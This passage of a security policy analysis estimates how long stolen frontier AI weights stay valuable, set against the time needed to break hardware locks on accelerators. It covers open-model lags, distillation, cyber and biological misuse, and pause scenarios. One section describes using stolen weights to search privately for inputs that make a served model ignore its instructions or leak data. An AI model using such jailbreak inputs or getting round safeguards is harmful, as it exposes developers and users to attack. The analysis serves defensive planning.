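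The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level, in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results from five attempts per model on each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well at every difficulty level as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was about five months behind.

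The higher figure comes from "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish without help. One range is a corporate network of about 20 machines, with a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of cyber skills even when new. AISI's higher figure therefore describes the best open model, and other open models lag further.

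AISI gives no confidence interval and treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has few ranges and a model may stall on one because it lacks either hacking skill or long-term planning. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so their true lag may be slightly shorter, though a thief would make that effort with a stolen model too.

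Epoch AI reached a similar result in October 2026 with its Cyber ECI, which applies the same statistical method to cyber benchmarks, including many that the general index leaves out. An early version, built from about fifteen benchmarks, mostly measured how well models construct exploits, the programs that take advantage of a software flaw. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that in the October results GLM-5.3, the best open model, matched the scores closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier.

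A closed model's lead over a free one can vary by task. Z.ai's own figures, repeated in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, put GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a test of vulnerability detection (84.5% against 83.8%) but well behind on a test of building exploits (54.4% against 78.0%). An attacker who only needs to find flaws could already use GLM-5.3, which is free, but one who needs working exploits would still gain a lot from stealing Mythos 5.

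Anthropic's researchers give a gap of five months, based on a cruder milestone. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. By September, they judged that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has reason to stress the dangers of Z.ai's models, but the gap agrees with the independent tests. It measures how long an open model took to cross a threshold, which can happen well before the open model matches the closed one's performance.

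In July, AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open models would match the large jumps of spring 2026. By the end of the year, one open model had. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Moonshot's model with a closed model from June. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights in November, so the lag was four months to launch and five months to download. The lag to download matters for the value of a stolen copy.

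### Time in commercial service

Retirement is the easiest end point to assign a date to, because developers announce when they will stop offering a model through their APIs. The table gives the approximate time in service for seven well-known models.

| Model | Release | Retirement | Months in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | July 2025 | 24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
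| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | June 2024 | October 2025 | 16 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | July 2025 | 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, second version | September 2024 | September 2025 | 12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |
| GPT-4.5 preview | February 2025 | July 2025 | 4½ |

The median is a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the ECI for 84 days and stayed on sale for more than a year afterwards. Customers build products around a particular model and are slow to switch. The developer keeps serving it for as long as their fees justify the hardware. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 after four and a half months, before it was obsolete, because it was very expensive to run.

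Retirement is therefore a poor measure of a stolen copy's value, but it affects how long an attacker has to steal one. While a model is on sale, the key service keeps releasing its key to accelerators, so an attacker who can already break that type of chip has the whole period to carry out the extraction, E. Once the model is retired, the developer can stop releasing the key, which leaves fewer places to attack, though the weights usually survive. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

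### The lead before release

All the lags above are counted from a closed model's public release, but a thief can steal the weights as soon as training ends. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They assume that Anthropic's Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the public release of the related model Fable.

If a model is stolen at the end of training, this waiting time adds to the public lag. GPT-4 spent seven months inside OpenAI, and DeepSeek-V2 took another 14 to match it, for a total lead of about 21 months. Developers also keep some models from the general public altogether. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview only to selected defenders of important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Epoch AI acknowledges that its index misses such models when they have too few public results,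 and that it may therefore underestimate the lag.

A lock on the machines that serve customers does not protect the weights that will take longest to become obsolete. Those weights belong to unreleased models, which developers are still training, testing and copying between research machines.

### Benchmarks and daily use

Open models may also look closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch cites evidence that they do worse than closed models on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. This is probably because open-model developers tune harder for the public tests. If so, an index built mostly from public benchmarks will show open models catching up before they actually have.

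Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, shows how much benchmark scores and users' preferences can differ. It may score higher on the SemiAnalysis benchmarks than Claude Fable 5, which was only weeks older, yet Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and partly to benchmarks being a poor measure of real work. Only the second reason is relevant to theft, because someone who steals the weights does not get the software. A joint government test by the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, also found Kimi K3 well below the newest frontier models in cyber skills (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

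Other errors can make the gap look too large. In October 2025 Epoch AI warned that this was probably true of the latest gap, because several new open models did not yet have enough results for a score. This kind of error disappears as results come in, but tuning for public tests biases the comparison for as long as those tests are in use.

### Distillation

Locking the weights does not prevent distillation, which is training one model to imitate another's outputs. Those outputs contain worked solutions that would otherwise take a lot of expert labour or computing to produce, so a developer who is behind can skip much of the trial and error.

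Sources disagree about how much time distillation saves. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models made by unauthorised distillation do not match the original's full performance and only appear comparable on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer held consistently, and cites GLM-5.1's cyber skills as a counterexample. Distillation may not be the main reason for the short lag. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) says the simplest explanation for that model's results is that Z.ai is very good at its work after years of building such models.

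No published figure separates the months a follower saves through distillation from those it saves through its own research. Distillation can begin only once outsiders have access to the model's outputs, so a developer who holds a model back for four months delays the start of any distillation by four months. Limiting who can use a model, or detecting customers who collect its outputs for distillation, could keep stolen weights valuable for longer, so the lock would also have to hold for longer.

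### The lifetimes to compare with D and E

For a model stolen on or after its public release, the comparison assumes a useful life of four to seven months. Four months is Epoch's estimate for general ability and the bottom of AISI's range for cyber. Seven months is the top of AISI's range, the top of Epoch's cyber estimate and about what the gap in ECI points implies. The upper half of the range deserves more weight because the four-month estimate for general ability treats open models as equal when they are probably still behind, and tuning for benchmarks makes open models look more capable than they are.

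A model stolen as soon as training ends would stay ahead for eight to fourteen months. The low end is the shorter public lag plus Mythos's 114-day wait before release, and the high end is the longer lag plus GPT-4's 218-day wait. GPT-4's 21 months is a fair stress test for a developer expecting a similar leap. If the lag halves again, as Cloutier and colleagues' pattern implies, a model's lead after release would fall to two or three months, and even a mediocre lock might outlast it.

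## What can a thief still do with an ageing model?

Free models catch up with a released frontier model in about four to seven months, but how quickly stolen weights lose their value depends on what the thief wants. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study of weight security, made this point in the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, when asked whether stolen weights matter much if the next generation soon surpasses them. In a contest between countries, he said, being surpassed does matter, though a theft might still give the attacker "years of advantage" over where it would otherwise have been. He worried more about people who want to do "something terrible". A model that can help them today can still help them after its developer has released a better one.

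The value half-life, h, is the time stolen weights take to lose half their value for a stated use. It is often shorter than the open-weight lag. If free models close the gap steadily over six months, half the advantage is gone after three months. But some skills, such as building an exploit that works, are useful only above a threshold. For those skills, the stolen model keeps nearly all its value until a free model crosses the threshold, so h is about as long as the lag.

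### Selling access

Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a thief could not profit from offering the stolen model as a public service. A state such as Russia has too few GPUs to compete with OpenAI on price. If the stolen model were still unreleased, the developer could release it and undercut the thief. Selling openly would also expose the theft, because a developer can train a model to respond in a recognisable way to a secret passphrase.

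Banerjee calls the post hastily written and gives no price data, but the available data support him. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year, which means it halves every 3.6 to 5.2 months.

The thief's profit would shrink faster than the price. Suppose, with invented figures, that customers pay $10 for output that costs the thief $3 to produce. The market price then falls five- to tenfold a year. The stolen model's size is fixed, so the thief's cost falls mainly as hardware improves, by a factor of about 1.3 a year according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The profit would halve in roughly two and a half to three and a half months and disappear after seven to eleven months. Better serving software would lengthen these times somewhat.

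A hidden service could charge extra for not asking customers who they are or why they want the model. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), attackers already use "illegal API resellers". But someone reselling access to a developer's own service can offer its newest model, so a thief with last year's weights would struggle to compete.

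The thief could instead sell the weights. Banerjee imagines a government paying $100 million or more, but doubts they would be worth much if open models are only a couple of months behind. The measured lag is longer, so a buyer in a hurry might still pay, though the price would fall with each month the thief spent looking for a buyer.

### Speeding up AI research

Banerjee thinks an unreleased model would be much more valuable to a thief than a released one if it speeds up AI research. His example is a future model that makes its owner's research five times faster. A country that was behind could run the stolen copy internally and might overtake its rivals. Without that speedup, he thinks an unreleased model might not be worth much more than a released one.

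The stolen model stops giving the thief an edge once rivals have equally good research tools, but the thief keeps what it learned in the meantime. With Banerjee's fivefold speed-up and an eight-month lead, the thief would do 40 months of research in eight. Even if the weights were then obsolete, the thief would be 32 months further along than without them. An eight-month lead could therefore produce the "years of advantage" that Nevo describes.

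The fivefold figure is hypothetical, and several things would reduce the gain. Research also needs computing power for experiments, which a stolen model does not supply. The developer has the same model and probably more chips, so the thief would gain ground on other followers more easily than on the developer. If research sped up generally, the stolen model would also become obsolete sooner.

### Copying the model's behaviour

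A thief can train another model on the stolen model's outputs, which is called distillation. Rivals already distil commercial models without their weights. In September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of obtaining billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic had earlier counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. China's Ministry of Commerce said the American accusations had no factual or legal basis.

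Having the weights would make this copying easier. Nobody could block the thief's accounts or limit the number of questions, and the developer could not alter the model's answers to spoil the copy, as the agencies recommend doing. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argues that better detection will make models built by unauthorised distillation unreliable. That argument does not apply to a thief who runs the teacher privately.

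The thief would also see the model's full reasoning, which commercial services often hide or summarise. *The Distillation Game* (2026) gives some idea of how much this reasoning helps in training another model. The researchers trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, on material from three commercial models. On school-level maths problems, it scored 3% after training on questions and answers alone, and 52–55% after training on worked reasoning. On harder problems the improvement was much smaller, from 11% to between 12% and 16%. Results from a three-billion-parameter model are also a poor guide to how much a frontier developer would gain.

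Outsiders may not need the weights to use a model as a teacher. Transformer's *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race* reports that in August 2026 researchers described a flaw that exposed the full reasoning of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which they had first reported in May. Rivals can therefore already learn partly from a released model, and having the weights makes this easier and more secret. That advantage shrinks further when the developer releases a better model to learn from. If a model is unreleased, theft may be the only way to start using it as a teacher.

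### Cyber operations

An old model remains useful against neglected computers. According to Martin, the NCSC said in November 2026 that none of the weaknesses exploited in a recent wave of AI-assisted attacks were new, and that the attackers' tools gave them no new capability. The attackers could do the work with cheap open models. A stolen frontier model would add little to this kind of attack, even if it were new.

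The stolen model would help much more with finding unknown flaws and building exploits for them. That advantage lasts until defenders fix the flaws or a free model can do the same. Defenders are fixing flaws faster. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, as saying that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. Each fix could remove a flaw that the thief had found or was about to find, though only on machines whose owners install it.

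A well-organised thief would use the model intensively in its first weeks and store the exploits it finds. Some would still work years after the model lost its lead, because nobody else had found the same flaws.

### Help with weapons

The danger of misuse depends on what a model can do, and a better model elsewhere does not reduce it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes in his newsletter a study of novices working on eight sets of biosecurity tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with access to language models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. The models, which included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, are all now well behind the frontier, but they can still give the same help they gave in 2025. The study tested knowledge rather than laboratory skill, so it does not show that the novices could have made a weapon.

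Laboratory safeguards, controls on dangerous materials and vaccines can reduce the harm, but they all take longer to put in place than a software patch.

### Studying a model still in service

Someone with the weights can search for inputs that make the model ignore its instructions or reveal data, and then use those inputs against the commercial service. The developer cannot monitor the search. Such attacks matter more as companies let models read their email and operate their software.

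A stolen copy keeps its value for this use even after a rival overtakes the model. That value lasts until the developer retires or retrains the model, and recent models have typically stayed on sale for about a year. It can outlast retirement if a successor shares the same weakness. But a developer can change the filters around a model without touching the weights, and a trick that worked on the stolen copy might then fail on the live service. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous biology questions rose by almost 30% after Google added refusals at the API level.

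There is little public evidence on using stolen weights for sabotage. The nearest account is the talk *Security*, in which Thiergart (2025) warns that stolen algorithmic secrets would allow better-informed sabotage. Thiergart adds that attackers would have reason to sabotage a leading developer even after their own models had caught up. Stolen weights could also help them plan such sabotage.

### Does an equal free model cancel the harm?

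Stolen weights give a thief an advantage over people who don't have them, and this relative value falls as others catch up. It accounts for nearly everything a thief gets from selling access or accelerating research. The model's absolute danger, meaning the harm someone could do with it, does not fall with age. Nevo's concern about misuse is about absolute danger.

One reply to Nevo is that a terrorist doesn't need the stolen model once anyone can download an equally capable one. The danger remains, but the theft no longer adds to it. Safeguards barely affect this argument, because a thief can remove them from stolen weights and those on open models are weak anyway. When SecureBio asked 52 models dangerous biology questions, even the most cautious open model refused fewer than half of the questions.

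The reply is sound as a test of a hardware lock. A lock can prevent only the harm that would follow from its failure, so its owner should ask how much harm a theft would add. The danger from models that are already openly available is a problem for other policies, because no lock on closed models can remove it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI calls the growing cyber skill of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

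But a free model can replace a stolen one only if it is as good at the skill the thief needs. Kimi K3 came close to the frontier on general benchmarks in July 2026, and UK AISI / CAISI then tested it on 41 recent flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. It never achieved the most serious result, which is being able to run any code on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. A thief with one of those models in July would therefore have had something that no download could replace. By November a newer Kimi model had matched a leading closed model from June, so the gap did not last long.

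Open models appear to take longer to catch up with closed ones in biology. SecureBio puts closed models about four months ahead in general, but estimated that Kimi K3 was 8.1 months behind them in biology, according to Transformer. A developer who used the general figure would expect the extra biological danger from a theft to end about four months before it actually does.

A later free release also cannot undo what happened before it. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* argues that even a brief lead gives governments and companies time to strengthen their defences before a capability spreads. A theft takes away some of that time, and defenders won't know this if nobody detects it, whereas a public release at least warns them.

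### Capabilities that nobody releases

The reply to Nevo depends on an equally capable open model eventually appearing, which may not happen for the most dangerous skills. OpenAI offers GPT-5.6-Cyber only through the most exclusive tier of its security programme, and the White House reportedly planned in August 2026 to bring open models under its AI framework once they reached the cyber skills of Anthropic's Mythos, Transformer reports. Open-model developers could also withhold a model or leave dangerous biology out of its training data. A stolen copy would then be the only uncontrolled source of the skill. Its marginal danger would equal its absolute danger until defences caught up, perhaps for years.

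Withholding models has not kept cyber skills scarce for long so far. In April 2026, while Anthropic was restricting access to Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.5. AISI found it about as capable as Mythos of carrying out a cyberattack, or slightly less so, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. GPT-5.5 was closed, so OpenAI could still monitor its users. In August, however, Z.ai said that GLM-5.3's ability to exploit flaws had developed faster than expected, and announced that it would publish the weights two weeks later. Withheld skills would stay scarce for long only if nearly every capable developer held back. That is more plausible for biological weapons than for hacking, because many defenders will also pay for hacking skills.

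### What the thief needs besides the weights

A thief can easily get the architecture and serving software, and Nevo considers the necessary expertise minor next to the cost of producing the weights. Computing power is a more serious limit, but how much a thief needs depends on the use. Nevo cited an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4 and a figure of less than half a cent for producing a thousand tokens with a large language model, so the training budget would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. His figures date from 2024, and Gundlach and colleagues have since found that the price of running frontier models is rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, as models grow and spend longer reasoning.

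Even so, running one copy of a very large model does not require a data centre. Forkast reports that Kimi K3's weights fill 1.4 terabytes. Eight of NVIDIA's B200 GPUs can hold them, but that leaves only about 60 gigabytes for the data the model works on, so a thief would probably want two eight-GPU servers. A criminal group could afford to rent them. The thief could also use the stolen model to train a smaller one. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate's judiciary committee that developers routinely do this with their own best models, and that Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models this way.

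A thief would need a data centre to sell access to many customers or to run thousands of copies as research assistants. The uses that need the most hardware are mostly those that lose their value fastest. Help with a weapon takes very little hardware and can stay useful for years, so a shortage of chips protects a developer's commercial lead much better than it protects the public.

### Why algorithmic knowledge may last longer

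A model's weights are one product of a developer's methods, which can produce many more models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), defines algorithmic insights as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Stolen weights give a thief a model to run immediately, while a stolen insight gives what the report calls a "generative advantage", because the thief can apply it to one generation of models after another. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. Someone who had stolen it before publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards.

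Stealing newer methods could save a developer a lot of computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research showing that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or fell roughly threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a similar rate for more recent gains in the efficiency of running models, 3.22 times a year, with a wide 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75. At threefold a year, a developer whose methods are two years out of date needs about nine times as much computing power to get the same result.

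Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some insights keep their special value for only weeks and others for years, depending on how soon a better method replaces them and how soon someone else makes the same discovery. They do not estimate how long that value typically lasts. A thief without the chips, data and engineers to train a model cannot use an insight directly, but could sell it to someone who has them.

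A hardware lock gives almost no protection to the research methods behind a model. Weights can reveal some of these methods, but Banerjee expects a thief to learn little about research from the weights alone. The rest is in source code, documents and employees' heads, and an employee can give away a short idea in conversation. Banerjee adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the algorithmic secrets too.

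### Plausible half-lives

Nobody has measured how fast stolen frontier weights lose their value. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The half-lives below are judgments based on the lags, prices and service times above. They apply only to the value the theft adds beyond what the thief could get without it, and they start at public release unless the row gives another starting point.

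| Use | What ends the value | Plausible half-life (judgment) | Hardware needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling access | Cheaper models of equal quality | 2–4 months | Data centre |
| AI research with a released model | Equal free models | 2–4 months, but the thief keeps the results | Data centre |
| AI research with an unreleased model, from the end of training | Public release, then equal free models | 4–7 months, but the thief keeps the results | Data centre |
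| Copying behaviour into another model | A better teacher, or a finished copy | 2–4 months | Several servers or more |
| Finding new flaws and building exploits | Patches, or a free model with the same skill | 4–7 months | A few servers |
| Attacking neglected computers | Free models are already good enough | Little added value from the start | One server or less |
| Help with biological weapons | A free model with equal biology skills | About 8 months, or years if nobody releases one | One or two servers |
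| Studying a model in service | Retirement or retraining | About 6 months, with most value gone after a year | One or two servers |

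## How should time to break be compared with a model's useful life?

Subtracting a model's useful life from the time needed to break a chip's lock can overstate the protection, because attackers can start when the chip goes on sale and don't have to start again for each new model. Data centres keep the chip running for years, and developers load one new model after another onto it. If a class break takes 30 months and a stolen model is worth little after four, subtraction suggests the lock has about two years to spare, but the break exposes every model loaded onto that chip after month 30.

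### The value left at the time of theft

Count the months from the day the chip goes on sale, and suppose the attacker buys one that day. A model reaches the chip m months later. If the attacker has not yet broken the lock, the model is safe for the D − m months that remain, plus the extraction time, E. If the break already exists, only E is left. The model's age at the time of theft, A, is therefore:

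A = max(D − m, 0) + E

The "max" keeps the first term from falling below zero for a model that arrives after the break.

Stolen weights lose half their value every h months, so the share of the original value left for the thief is:

share left = 2^(−A/h)

If the advantage the weights give halves at regular intervals, the same fraction describes both that advantage on the day of the theft and the total advantage still to come.

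### Fifteen models on one chip

As an illustration, suppose a chip serves for 60 months and a new model arrives every four months from month 0 to month 56, making 15 models, each equally valuable when new. Let D be 30 months, E one month and h four months. This D is generous, since the newest server processors had lasted 12 to 22 months before TEE.fail. This h is a middling value for the uses of stolen weights discussed above.

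| Model reaches the chip in month | Age at theft (months) | Share of value left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 0.5% |
| 12 | 19 | 4% |
| 20 | 11 | 15% |
| 24 | 7 | 30% |
| 28 | 3 | 59% |
| 32 to 56 (seven models) | 1 | 84% each |

Subtraction gives the right answer for the first model, which is nearly worthless by the time the thief gets it, but it fails badly for the last seven. Over all 15 models, the thief captures value equal to that of 7.1 new models, or about 47% of the total. If the thief had to start afresh with each model, they would capture only 0.5%, so the subtraction argument understates the loss by a factor of about 100.

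More than four-fifths of the attacker's gain comes from models that did not exist when the break succeeded. It could therefore be worth spending years breaking a chip even if every model running on it today will be obsolete by then.

### Why extraction time matters more than the first break

Raising E alone from one month to six cuts the thief's share from 47% to about 20%. To get the same result by delaying the first break, the chip's designers would have to raise D from 30 months to almost 50.

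Starting from the example, the first extra month of E lowers the thief's share by about 7.5 percentage points, about five times as much as an extra month of D, because D delays the attacker once, whereas E delays every theft. Four more months of D protect roughly one more model out of 15, so each extra month lowers the thief's share by about 1.4 points. Each extra month of E lowers the value of every stolen model by 16%.

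| D (months) | Thief's share if E = 1 | Thief's share if E = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 35% |
| 12 | 72% | 30% |
| 24 | 56% | 24% |
| 30 | 47% | 20% |
| 36 | 39% | 16% |
| 48 | 22% | 9% |
| 60 | 6% | 2% |

A lock that attackers break on the first day, but that still takes them six months of work per model, loses 35% of the value (the top right-hand figure). A lock that holds for 30 months and then takes them one month per model loses 47%, so a buyer who considers only how long a chip has gone unbroken would choose the worse of the two.

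This advantage depends on E being long compared with h. Lengthening an extraction from an hour to a week achieves almost nothing when the model stays valuable for months. Many of the published attacks on server processors recover a key in under an hour, and a thief who already has the encrypted weights needs little besides that key. With E close to zero, the thief's share in the example rises to 56%.

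A long E can also protect more than the formula implies. If each extraction takes six months and a new model comes out every four, an attacker who can work on only one model at a time has to skip some. The 20% figure applies to an attacker with enough people and equipment to run extractions in parallel.

### When nobody knows the break date

Developers do not know the time to break, D, in advance, and may not know it afterwards if the attacker keeps quiet. They can still assign probabilities to different values of D and average the thief's share across them. Suppose the break is equally likely to take 6, 30 or 54 months. The thief would then capture 79%, 47% or 14% of the value, an average of 46%. This is almost the same as the 47% for a certain D of 30 months, because the thief's share falls in a nearly straight line as D rises, so the larger share from an early break is about offset by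 the smaller share from a late one.

On average, the developer loses a little under half of the models' value, but the actual loss could be much larger or smaller because all 15 models depend on the same lock. If the lock fails early, the developer loses most of the value, and if it lasts, the developer keeps most of it. Storing more models behind the same lock does not spread that risk.

A lopsided distribution also raises the thief's expected share. If the attacker instead has the same chance of success every month, about 3.3%, the average D is 30 months. The chance of a break in the first year is then one in three, and the chance that the lock outlives the chip is about one in seven. The thief's expected share rises to 52%. Locks that last very long pull up the average D, but protection is hardly any use after the chip is retired, so they cannot make up for the early failures.

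Uncertainty about D raises the expected loss most for the first models on a chip. If D is fixed at 30 months, a model released with the chip loses 0.5% of its value to the thief. If the chip instead has a constant monthly chance of being broken, the expected loss is about 14%. A chip's newness is therefore much weaker evidence that nobody has broken it than a single estimate of D suggests.

### How long accelerators stay in service

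Cloud companies have kept their chips running for longer than sixty months. Google began offering NVIDIA's P100 on its cloud in September 2017, according to AIwire's *Google Joins Rush to Nvidia Cloud GPUs* (2017), and Google Cloud lists its shutdown date as 15 September 2026, about nine years later. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, writes that Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 at eight years, that both companies dropped the older K80 at about seven, and that none of these chips were retired because they had stopped working.

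Some estimates of wear are much higher. *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025) quotes David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, as saying that about 9% of GPUs fail each year. Zeoli argues that the widely repeated 9% figure misreads Meta's report on training its Llama 3 model. Meta counted interruptions to the training job, and most memory errors need only a restart.

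Counts of replaced cards support Zeoli. On Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, technicians replaced 0.36% of the A100s and 0.82% of the H100s per year, though the H100 figure is based on only 146 days. Bode and Bauer (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, found that faults in the links between Delta's GPUs did not always stop a user's job, which is another reason not to count every error as a dead chip. Even if 1% of cards failed each year, about 95% would still work after five years.

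There is more dispute about how long the chips are worth running. According to Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, the large cloud companies used to spread the cost of a server over three or four years and now use five or six. In early 2025, Amazon shortened the period for some equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argues that resale prices do not support a life of five or six years. It predicted that the H100 would become uneconomic in data centres short of power once Blackwell chips were plentiful.

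So far the rental market has gone against that prediction. Zeoli reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The older A100 rents for at least $1.02 an hour and costs about $0.40 an hour to run. In August 2026, the cloud company CoreWeave signed an A100 contract that lasts until 2029. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, cautions that a chip can still work without having earned enough to justify the investment. That matters to shareholders, but a thief can use any chip that can still obtain a key, whether or not it is profitable.

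None of this shows that developers run their newest models on five-year-old chips. Bader thinks a GPU is useful for training for 18 to 24 months and then for inference for about another five years, and the largest models may need the memory and fast links of the latest hardware. The formula should use the period during which developers keep deploying new frontier models on a given chip generation. That period may be much shorter than the chip's working life, and the result depends heavily on it.

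| New models keep arriving for | Models | Thief's share if D = 30 | Thief's share if D = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 6 | 5% | 54% |
| 36 months | 9 | 23% | 64% |
| 60 months | 15 | 47% | 72% |

A developer who moved every new model to new chips within two years would lose very little to an attacker who needed 30 months to break a chip. This is the best case for the subtraction argument, but it depends on never serving a new model on old chips. A single contract to do so, perhaps because the new chips have sold out, would expose that model to the old break. Changing chips every two years is also no defence against an attacker who needs only one year.

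The H100 went on sale in 2022, and demand for it was still rising in 2026. Three to five years therefore seems more realistic than two. Sixty months is at the top of that range, so the 47% in the example is a fairly high estimate for D = 30.

### If AI progress slows

Stolen weights lose their value as other models catch up, so an agreement that slows the development of those models keeps the weights valuable for longer. In the original example of 15 releases, with D at 30 and E at one month, the thief captures about 79% of the total if the weights lose half their value in 24 months instead of four.

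| Value half-life, h | Thief's share if E = 1 | Thief's share if E = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 36% | 6% |
| 4 months | 47% | 20% |
| 8 months | 59% | 38% |
| 24 months | 79% | 68% |

Lengthening extraction time, the remedy that worked best before, also helps less when progress is slower. Five more months more than halved the loss when h was four, but they make little difference when the weights stay valuable for years. Even if the lock held for the chip's full 60 months, a thief who could still get the key would capture 44% of the value, compared with 6% at the faster pace.

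Slower progress would probably also mean fewer releases, but this has little effect on the thief's share. With only three models, released in months 0, 24 and 48, the share is 73%.

How long stolen weights keep their value depends largely on which developers the agreement slows. Epoch AI measured the gap between the best closed and open models, and at the pace of early 2026, open developers need about seven months to cover it. The gap is similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If every developer worked at a sixth of that pace, covering it would take three and a half years, and the value half-life would lengthen in proportion, from four months to 24. But if only the leading companies stopped and others continued at full speed, open models would catch up in about seven months, and the stolen weights would then have little value left, however long the leaders waited.

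A lock therefore doesn't have to hold as long under a national pause as under a worldwide one. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes starting with a temporary, mandatory pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. Unless foreign and open-weight developers joined, American weights would become obsolete at least as fast under such a pause as they do now. An international agreement that also stopped anyone from publishing equally capable weights would make theft most rewarding, because attackers would have no free substitute to wait for.

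#### A complete freeze

In a complete freeze, h has no limit and the share of value left stays at 100% whatever the model's age. The formula then gives the same result for a theft in the first month as for one in the fiftieth, although the earlier theft gives the thief much more time to use the model. The better measure is how many months of the agreement remain after the theft. If the agreement has L months left when the model reaches the chip, the thief can use a frontier model for L − A months. The lock succeeds only if A is at least as long as L.

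Suppose a five-year freeze begins on the day a new chip goes on sale. If D is 30 months and E is one month, the thief gets the weights after 31 months and has 29 months left to use them. If the freeze instead began when the chip was already 30 months old, the thief would need only one month and would have 59 left. AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require companies to slow down with almost no preparation. A freeze imposed that quickly would have to rely on the locks already in data centres, and attackers might have been studying some of them for years.

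#### The proposals of late 2026

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the proposal leaves open where the first limit would be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

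Each limit would end with an achievement, not on a set date, so the designers of a hardware lock could not know whether L was six months or ten years. They would need to allow for a long delay, because slow progress in safety research would keep the limit in place and the weights valuable.

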